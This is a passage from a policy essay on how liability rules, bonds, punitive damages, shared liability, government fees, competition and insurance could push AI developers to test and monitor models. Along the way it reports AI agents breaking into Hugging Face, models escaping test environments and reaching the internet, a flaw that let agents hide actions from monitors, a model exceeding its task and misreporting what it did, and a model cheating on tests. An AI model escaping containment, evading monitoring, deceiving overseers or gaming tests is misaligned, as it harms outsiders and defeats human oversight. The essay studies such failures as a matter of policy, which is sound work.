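After adjusting for oil prices and other trends, Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Fewer firms left the next year, so some of these firms may have left only slightly earlier than they would have anyway, but rising oil prices could also explain the drop. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed produced about 5% less oil and gas.

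The number of wells abandoned each month by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) notes that small drillers accounted for the improvement, while large drillers' violations barely changed. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% after allowing for changes in neighbouring Louisiana.

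The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits, because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to compare statewide totals. Another change in Texas could in principle have caused the fall in blowouts. But he checked every other oil and gas rule the state's regulator introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002, and found that most were procedural.

Some of the improvement came from replacing firms rather than making them more careful. The firms that left were more likely to have poor environmental records, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better ones. A similar requirement for AI might change who builds powerful systems as much as how they test them.

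The bonds were also too small to cover every clean-up. A firm with 100 or more wells had to post $250,000, which is at most $2,500 per well. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* cites an estimate that plugging a deep, modern shale well could cost as much as $300,000.

A large company can also sell its old wells to a company with fewer assets to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023 and found that low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and that the new owners were less likely to plug them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes one such buyer, Remnant, which acquired several hundred ageing wells in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. An AI developer might similarly leave its most dangerous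 tests to a small contractor.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. American law capped an offshore operator's liability for spill damages at $75 million, not counting cleanup costs. BP eventually estimated its total bill at about $65 billion.

The two figures cover different costs, since the $65 billion includes clean-up costs and fines, which the cap never limited. The cap also didn't protect a company that had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP promised early on to pay all legitimate claims regardless of the cap, and under pressure from President Obama it agreed to set aside $20 billion. A judge found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, so it would probably have lost the cap's protection anyway.

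A liability cap therefore doesn't always limit what a company pays, at least when the company is rich and wants to keep operating in the country where it caused the harm. But BP could pay $65 billion because it was one of the world's largest companies. A small driller would have gone bankrupt long before paying that much, with or without a cap.

It is hard to tell whether the cap made BP less careful before the explosion, because that depends on what its managers expected to pay. But BP had tens of billions of dollars to lose and still didn't prevent the disaster. A firm that can pay for a disaster has a reason to look for problems, but it may still miss or ignore them, as happened at Boeing.

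### Keeping poor firms out

A government could require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do anything dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A firm able to pay $100,000 might run the plant responsibly, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude it. Compulsory insurance could let the firm pay for the risk through its premiums instead.

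For AI, a requirement of $100 billion would leave only a few developers and would still cover less than 1% of a $16 trillion loss. Courts could also make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, so that a rich developer couldn't avoid liability by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with little money. This helps only if the parent has enough money to cover the harm.

Criminal penalties and safety rules don't depend on a firm's wealth the way liability does. A manager may fear prison even if the company has no assets, and a regulator can demand a safeguard before a system runs. But Shavell points out that safety rules work only as well as the regulator can design them. They also don't charge the firm for the risk that remains, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity.

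### Extra damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's own losses. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because afterward there might be no one left to collect the money.

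Suppose a developer's systems create $1 billion a year in expected harm that it could never pay for, and also cause ten smaller incidents a year. The court would add $100 million to the damages for each incident, so the developer would expect to pay an extra $1 billion a year. If a $300 million safeguard halved both the number of incidents and the risk of catastrophe, the developer would buy the safeguard because it would save $500 million in extra damages.

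In Weil's example, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. The trial harms 100 participants, each by $100,000. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

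Preventing some small incidents does little to prevent a catastrophe. A developer could stop its agents from deleting databases by blocking delete commands, but this might do nothing to stop them from helping a terrorist. Weil would therefore charge more for an incident if the cheapest way of preventing it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. He describes this connection as an elasticity, which is 1 if measures that reduce incidents by 10% also reduce the larger risk by 10%, and 0.25 if they reduce the larger risk by only 2.5%.

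Suppose five of the ten incidents have an elasticity of 1 and five have an elasticity of 0.25. A court that divided the $1 billion in proportion to elasticity would add $160 million to the damages for each of the first five and $40 million for each of the others. The developer would still expect to pay $1 billion, but it would have more reason to prevent the five incidents with the higher elasticity.

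#### Whether warning incidents will happen

Weil's proposal works only if smaller accidents happen first. If the developer expected one relevant incident every hundred years instead of ten every year, the extra damages for that incident would have to be $100 billion. A developer with $20 billion couldn't pay them, so they would have the same weakness as ordinary damages. Weil accepts that developers may take too much risk if they are confident that few warning incidents will occur, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

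Developers have already had many small incidents, including the 44 that METR counted. Some of the agents involved might have done much more damage if they had been more capable or had different goals. But a system that hides its intentions until it can take control may not fail visibly before it causes a catastrophe.

The developer might also prevent only the warning incidents. In the simple version of the example, halving the ten incidents would save the developer $500 million even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil's weighting is meant to stop this, but the court would need to know how each safeguard affects a disaster that has never happened.

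A court can also award punitive damages only if a victim sues, and Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to. The prospect of a very large award might encourage more victims to sue, but it wouldn't help those who never discover who harmed them.

#### Whether courts could set the amount

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to make those damages many times larger than the victim's losses. In Weil's drug trial, the punitive damages would be 200 times larger. He says state courts or legislatures could change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers would know about it before an accident.

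Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate the probabilities consistently. If one jury put the risk in the drug trial at 0.02% and another put it at 2%, the punitive damages would be $200 million in the first case and $20 billion in the second. Trout thinks a developer facing such uncertain awards might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than better safeguards. He also thinks the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process.

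Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk requires at least a rough estimate of that risk. He adds that a jury has more information than a regulator who must decide in advance, because the jury has seen how a particular system failed. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on regulators instead. But a jury has to choose an exact sum, while a regulator can require better monitoring after deciding only that its benefits exceed its costs. Jurors who have just heard about a frightening accident may also overestimate how close it came to a catastrophe.

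Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. They worry that strict liability could discourage innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage a project only if the risks exceeded the expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise research with wider benefits. This answer assumes courts get the damages roughly right. If courts set damages much too high, developers could abandon useful products.

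In *The limits of liability*, Weil adds that developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and that a court may struggle to collect damages from a company with few assets in the country where the harm occurred. Governments can often exempt themselves from lawsuits, so liability would do little to restrain an AI project that a government had taken over.

### Hanson's formula

In 2023, Hanson proposed a different way to set extra damages, in which the court counts warning signs instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe. His formula is (M + H) × Fᴺ, where H is the harm to the victim, M is a fixed addition, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is how many of eight listed conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions include negligent monitoring by the owner, as well as an AI system improving itself, deceiving people, resisting its owners' control and stealing property.

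Suppose an AI agent causes $9 million of harm, the fixed addition is $1 million and the multiplier is 2. If four conditions contributed, the owner would pay $160 million. If the owner had monitored the agent properly and the same harm had still occurred, only three conditions would apply and the owner would pay $80 million. The formula gives the owner a direct reason to monitor, even if monitoring doesn't prevent every accident.

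Hanson expects most routes to catastrophe to produce many near misses, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails. He would charge more for closer misses, but only if someone suffered harm. His proposal therefore depends on warning incidents as much as Weil's does.

Counting conditions is easier than estimating a 0.2% chance of disaster, and it makes the damages more predictable. But those damages may bear little relation to the actual risk. Two of Hanson's conditions, acting as an agent and being able to do a wide range of tasks, now describe many ordinary commercial products. With a multiplier of 2, those two conditions alone would quadruple the damages when a harmless type of agent made a costly mistake. The formula also provides no method for choosing the multiplier.

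### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when one leading AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. It resembles the funds through which American insurers cover the customers of a failed insurer.

In the $100 billion example, the responsible developer would pay $20 billion. If four equally risky rivals shared the rest, each would also owe $20 billion. The $300 million safeguard would still save the responsible developer only $100 million a year, but it would also save each rival $100 million. The five companies could pay $60 million each for the safeguard, and all would gain.

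The rivals might not reach that agreement, because each would prefer the others to pay. They may also be unable to tell how dangerous another company's system is, since developers keep much of their work secret. Friedman thinks the companies would respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety research and agreeing on outside audits. He would exempt genuine safety agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal.

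Under Friedman's plan, a riskier company would owe a larger share. He suggests estimating risk from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but a company that doubled its testing would owe the same share as before. A formula that credited effective testing would be fairer and would encourage more testing, but it would be much harder to write.

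Sharing the bill could create moral hazard, because a developer might take less care if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's main answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money. In the example, that developer would still have $20 billion at stake, as it did before. He would consider exceptions if a developer's collapse might itself be dangerous, for instance because it was close to a major safety breakthrough. That developer might then have to repay its rivals over time.

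The rivals might also have less money when they had to pay. A disaster caused by one AI system could scare customers away from all AI developers and reduce the value of every developer at once. Even in good times, the five companies in the example would have only $100 billion between them, which would cover that loss but not nearly the losses from a pandemic.

### Paying the government in advance

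Governments have more money than companies and often end up helping the victims of a disaster anyway. Trout proposes a mandatory program in which the government promises to cover catastrophic losses from AI and charges developers a fee for every large training run.

The government can collect a fee in advance, whereas damages are due only after a catastrophe, when nobody may be able to pay. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against extinction. The government's promise to pay would be worthless in that case, but the fee could still give developers a reason to reduce the risk.

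If the government charged the full expected loss in the example, the developer would pay $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard. This only works if the fee falls when the developer becomes safer. Trout criticises the fees that the American government charged nuclear power plants for a similar promise, because they depended only on a plant's maximum output and did not fall when an operator trained its staff better.

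To set better fees, Trout would regularly survey experts, including people at the AI companies. He would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks each person for an estimate and a prediction of what others will say, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of the experts say the risk is above 1%, but the group predicted that only 25% would, those who gave that answer earn more. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for people who expect most others to be honest.

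Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee and using mostly independent experts. He would spend the fees on safety research, with the government adding more to projects that many developers contribute to.

His basic fee would still depend largely on computing power, adjusted for more efficient training methods. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, the fee would share some of the weakness of the nuclear fees. It might discourage very large training runs without encouraging better monitoring.

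Weil opposes copying the American nuclear system, which limits operators' liability and leaves the public to bear losses above the limit. He thinks the system makes sense for compensating victims but gives developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Trout's fee would address part of that objection by charging for the risk the government takes on.

But if the fee were too low, the government's promise could make a developer less careful. Suppose the experts thought that the $100 billion loss had a 0.1% chance each year, when the developer knew it was 1%. The fee would be $100 million, and halving the risk would save the developer at most $50 million. Without the government's promise, halving the risk would have saved the developer $100 million, because it could have lost its own $20 billion.

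## Does competition between developers raise or lower testing?

Competition between developers can raise or lower testing. A developer can win customers by selling a more reliable model, which usually takes more testing, or by releasing a model before its rivals do, which leaves less time to test. The effect depends on how well customers can judge reliability and how much an early release is worth.

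### Reliability and speed

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year and loses $1,000 whenever it fails. One vendor's agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and another's once in 10,000. The more reliable agent saves the company $9,000 a year, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much more for it. With 2,000 such customers, the more reliable vendor could earn up to $18 million a year from its lower failure rate. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model have a similar reason to do safety work, because fewer accidents help them take business from each other.

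The careful vendor earns this money only if customers can tell which agent fails less often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests based on the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems 56% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations. Both findings may be correct, since the tests were different, but a customer can't tell from them which model is safer for its own work.

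Customers can easily see which model comes out first. If a model would bring in $20 million a month, two more months of testing would delay $40 million in sales, and some customers might sign with a rival and stay there.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list other advantages of being early, such as first access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find these advantages are often larger than those of being early. They therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case that assumes being first is at least moderately valuable.

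Developers may also compete to stay ahead of each other indefinitely. A developer with a large lead has less reason to cut its testing than one with a rival close behind.

### Two developers choose a test period

Askell and colleagues describe a collective action problem as one in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Here, cooperating means testing properly, and the companies can still compete on price and quality.

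Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to test a new model for six months or two. If they release together, each earns $100 million. If one releases first, it takes $40 million from the other. A developer that tests for two months has a 20% chance of an accident that costs it $50 million, an expected loss of $10 million. The table shows expected profits in millions of dollars.

| | B tests for six months | B tests for two months |
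|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 130 |
| A tests for two months | A 130, B 60 | A 90, B 90 |

If B tests for six months, A can raise its profit from 100 to 130 by testing for two months instead of six. If B tests for two months, A can raise its profit from 60 to 90 by doing the same. A therefore cuts its testing whatever B does, and B cuts its testing for the same reason. Each earns 90, although each would have earned 100 if both had tested for six months.

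Now suppose an accident at either company would scare customers away from both and cost each $225 million, and a second accident would do no further damage. If both test for two months, the chance of at least one accident is 36%.

| | B tests for six months | B tests for two months |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A 100, B 100 | A 15, B 95 |
| A tests for two months | A 95, B 15 | A 19, B 19 |

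If both developers test for six months, neither can now gain by cutting its testing alone, because its profit would fall from 100 to 95. Economists call this an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both to test only briefly. If B cuts its testing, A earns 19 by doing the same and only 15 by testing for six months, because A's tests can't protect it from B's accident.

The shared loss encourages caution only because the careless developer bears part of it. If the careless developer alone lost the $225 million, A would test for six months even if B didn't, because A would earn 60 instead of 55. An accident that mostly hurt the careful rival would give the careless developer no new reason to test.

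With the shared loss, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks the chance that B will test fully is p, Askell and colleagues' condition for A to do the same is:

p × 100 + (1 − p) × 15 > p × 95 + (1 − p) × 19

This holds when p is above about 44%, so trust is one of the five factors they think make cooperation more likely. The other four concern the payoffs. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more when everyone cooperates, lose less when a rival doesn't reciprocate, gain less from cutting corners alone, and lose more when everyone cuts corners.

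A fine could change the result in the first table. If a regulator fined developers $35 million for skipping the longer test, a developer that cut its testing alone would earn $95 million instead of $130 million, so both developers would test for six months. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customer pressure explain why drug companies don't usually race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from an early release.

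Repeated releases can also discourage developers from cutting their testing. In the first table, A gains 30 by cutting its testing once. If B then cuts its own testing on every later model, A loses 10 each time, which cancels its gain after three more releases. But B has to find out what A did, and a developer may not disclose how long it tested. The threat of retaliation is also a weak deterrent if one release could give A a permanent lead.

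Companies can also set up a body to check each other. The American nuclear industry has one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose real penalties.

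### Safety research that rivals can copy

Testing one model mainly helps its developer and that developer's customers, but a better way of testing could help every developer. Suppose a new method would cost $50 million to invent and save each of five developers $20 million. The total savings would be $100 million, but no developer would pay $50 million to save $20 million. Each would rather wait for another to pay and then copy the method, which is called free-riding. They could split the cost at $10 million each, but a developer that refused to pay would still get the method once the others published it.

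A developer could keep its method secret and use it to sell a safer model. It would then have more reason to pay for the research, but its rivals' models would stay less safe.

Developers copy each other's safety work. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies later built similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this and calls it a "race to the top". A developer that cared only about profit might also want its rivals to adopt expensive safeguards, so that they couldn't undercut it by skipping them.

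A developer sometimes funds work that helps everyone because its own share of the benefit is large enough. While testing its defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli released a corrected version that anyone could install, including OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI needed to secure its own systems whether or not its competitors benefited. Free-riding is a bigger obstacle to research that no single company needs enough to fund alone.

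### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment, which Anthropic removed on 24 February 2026.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments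 … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

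The second promise resembles A's best choice in the second table, where A tests fully if it expects B to. But the promise applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be 41%. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut testing is greatest.

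Anthropic also gave other reasons for the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. These reasons are reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive pause would also have a motive to give them.

Some critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the change may have reduced trust, and a developer that no longer believes a rival's promises has less reason to keep its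 own.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Neither that update nor the two that followed by the end of May restored the old commitment. Being free to pause doesn't give rivals much assurance that Anthropic will.

### OpenAI's pauses

Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI nevertheless slowed down briefly on its own that summer.

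On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

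Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It said securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figure. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September. Anthropic also paused some of its training after the summer's incidents.

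OpenAI stopped again after 20 September, when a research model in training got onto the internet. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Either the alert wasn't of the most serious kind, or staff didn't follow OpenAI's new 30-minute rule.

This second pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. It ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI checked whether teams of AI agents could break out of its test environments. Some escaped and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used.

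Outside researchers had also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found it in a trial review earlier in the year and described it on 22 October. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

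OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. A developer six months ahead of a rival could stop for that long and stay ahead, but one only two weeks ahead could lose its lead. The pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without an agreement, but they don't show whether one would stop for a year.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.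 But it was better at persisting with difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up an improvement by shelving it.

This decision fits Hanson's argument better than the pauses do. OpenAI found the fault before release, and the fault would have hurt paying customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Anthropic had found a comparable fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programmers' tests, but released the model anyway.

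However, OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and customers could keep buying them. A developer whose best product was a year old would have found it much harder to cancel a replacement.

### Calls to slow down together

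Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for restraint. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of the letter's signers still wanted fast progress and objected only to an extreme acceleration, and that its opponents didn't want to slow down at all.

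If every developer slowed down, each could test for longer without falling behind. But a company's public call for a slowdown is weak evidence that it will slow down itself, because in the first table A gains most when B tests for six months and A doesn't. An agreement would be more convincing if outsiders could check the tests. It might also need an antitrust exemption like the one Friedman proposes, since companies that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

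OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018. Askell and colleagues quote its commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI before OpenAI did. A developer that trusted this promise would have less to fear from taking its time. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was close enough and careful enough.

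### Why the developers held back

OpenAI had commercial reasons to be careful in August and September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* links to a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Losing 1% of that would cost it more than $400 million a year. Another break-in could have reduced the price of the shares it was preparing to sell.

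OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid stricter laws. American politicians were calling for new measures, and *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A company that has just paused voluntarily can more easily argue that it doesn't need a law forcing it to.

Or the people in charge may have believed that continuing was dangerous. In September, OpenAI described the August pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work that it couldn't make safe enough. Askell and colleagues don't believe that AI companies are motivated only by profit, and they warn that treating companies as if they were could make them behave that way.

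OpenAI had kept testing after the warnings in May, June and early July, which suggests that outside pressure mattered. But the attack was much more serious than those warnings, so OpenAI might have paused after it even if nobody outside the company had known.

The slowdown of Astra is harder to attribute to bad publicity about the model itself, since Astra played no part in the attack and OpenAI acted on its own test results. The same is true of the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model that reached the internet on 20 September. But OpenAI made both decisions within weeks of a public incident, when releasing a model that then misbehaved would have been especially embarrassing.

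## Can insurers supply the monitoring that firms leave out?

OpenAI's caution in August and September 2026 followed an attack that had been in the news for weeks. Public attention fades, but a developer's insurer would have a reason to check its work every year, because the insurer would pay for the next failure.

Insurers can reduce the losses they pay for in several ways. They can inspect customers before selling them a policy, refuse to cover them until they fix a problem, or charge them less for taking precautions. They can include a deductible, which makes customers pay the first part of every loss. After an accident, they can investigate and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's conditions. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

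But insurance creates moral hazard, because a customer has less to lose from a failure that its insurer will pay for. Insurance makes AI safer only if the insurer's checks increase the customer's care by more than the coverage reduces it.

### When checks outweigh moral hazard

Both effects show up if the company in the earlier example buys insurance. The figures are again in thousands of dollars a year. Suppose an insurer offers to cover every loss, and inspecting the company's tests would cost the insurer 5.

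| Arrangement | Testing | Remaining loss | Total cost, including inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance; company recognises the whole loss | 43 | 63 | 106 |
| No insurance; company recognises a quarter of the loss | 12 | 126 | 138 |
| Full cover at a fixed premium, no inspection | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Full cover at a premium that falls as testing rises | 43 | 63 | 111 |

With a fixed premium, the company saves nothing by testing, so it stops. If the premium always equals the expected loss plus the cost of inspection, the company saves a dollar in premiums for every dollar of loss that its tests prevent. It then tests as much as a company that pays for its own failures and knows what they cost.

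Insurance prevents no further failures at a company that already counted the whole loss. It only adds the cost of inspection, though the company might still want protection from a very bad year. For the company that counted only a quarter of the loss, insurance lowers the total cost from 138 to 111. But that company probably wouldn't buy the policy, because it thinks its failures and tests cost it 43 a year, while the insurer wants it to spend 43 on tests and pay a premium of 68.

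In his 2025 article, Trout uses the same comparison to judge when insurance reduces harm. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from a law requiring AI insurance, but he says the company didn't fund the research.

Trout first asks why firms in an industry take too little care. They might, for example, be unable to pay for a disaster, be racing a rival, or have overconfident founders. Without a problem of this kind, an insurer has nothing to correct. He then asks how hard an insurer would try to correct the problem, which depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and how much competition the insurer faces.

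He expects the largest gain from insuring rare, very expensive harm to outsiders, who, unlike customers, can't punish a seller for a bad product. Managers also tend to ignore rare disasters, while insurers' business depends on estimating them. European rules require an insurer to hold enough money to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which forces it to study unlikely events.

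Insurers also try harder when more money is at stake. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can sell cheap policies and adjust its prices as claims come in. It can't afford to wait for claims to learn about catastrophic risks. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

Trout's examples of catastrophes that harm outsiders include a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. About seven months after Trout gave this example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An insurer covering harm to outsiders would have had a reason to ask how OpenAI contained its tests.

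Most of Trout's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't try to measure the size of the effect. The pollution studies he cites fit his argument fairly well. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to make firms more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce accidents. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, but Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. However, those drivers volunteered and were already safer than average.

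### Four earlier attempts

#### Electrical goods

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was bringing new fire hazards into buildings. The laboratory tests products and writes safety standards. If 50 insurers each paid $10,000 to test the same lamp, they would spend $500,000 to learn what they could all learn from one test. A shared laboratory also reduces free-riding among insurers.

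It is hard to say how many fires the laboratory prevented, because wiring codes and electrical equipment improved over the same period, and no otherwise similar country went without such tests.

#### Anaesthesia

In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists began collecting insurers' files on finished malpractice claims, in what became the Closed Claims Project. A single hospital might go years without an anaesthetic death, but the pooled files showed patterns, such as patients running short of oxygen before anyone noticed. Trout and colleagues say the project produced best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get.

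The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reported in 1999 that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 1 in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000. Other researchers have disputed figures that low.

The project doesn't account for all of the improvement. Hospitals began using pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood through a fingertip, and anaesthetists got safer drugs, better machines and more training. Their professional society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published most of its findings.

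The project is still an encouraging model for AI, because customers who each see a failure once in a century could learn from everyone else's claims. But an anaesthetist's job changed little between 1985 and 1990, whereas an AI model may be out of date before claims involving it are settled. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely more on testing and less on records of past losses.

#### Nuclear power

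American Nuclear Insurers covers harm that nuclear plants do to outsiders. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to adjust each plant's premium. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, who are the plant operators. A plant that wants a policy from the mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections affect the plant's premium.

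The institute can be tough on its members. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which managers at a member company ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Insurance didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plant's operator for harm to outsiders. Nuclear operators set up the institute and the mutual only after the accident. A 1975 law already required them to share the cost of a large accident, but they would pay only after it happened, and Trout notes that this arrangement didn't lead them to police one another. Friedman's plan to make AI developers share a rival's unpaid damages would also collect the money afterwards, so it might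 have the same weakness.

Trout regards the institute as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the operators also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them, and a federal regulator could take away their licences. Nobody has separated the effect of the insurance from that of these other pressures.

#### Cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking resembles AI insurance more closely, because in both cases the technology changes quickly and one fault can affect thousands of companies. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in a 2025 paper that the record of hacking insurance shows the limits of relying on insurance to make AI safer.

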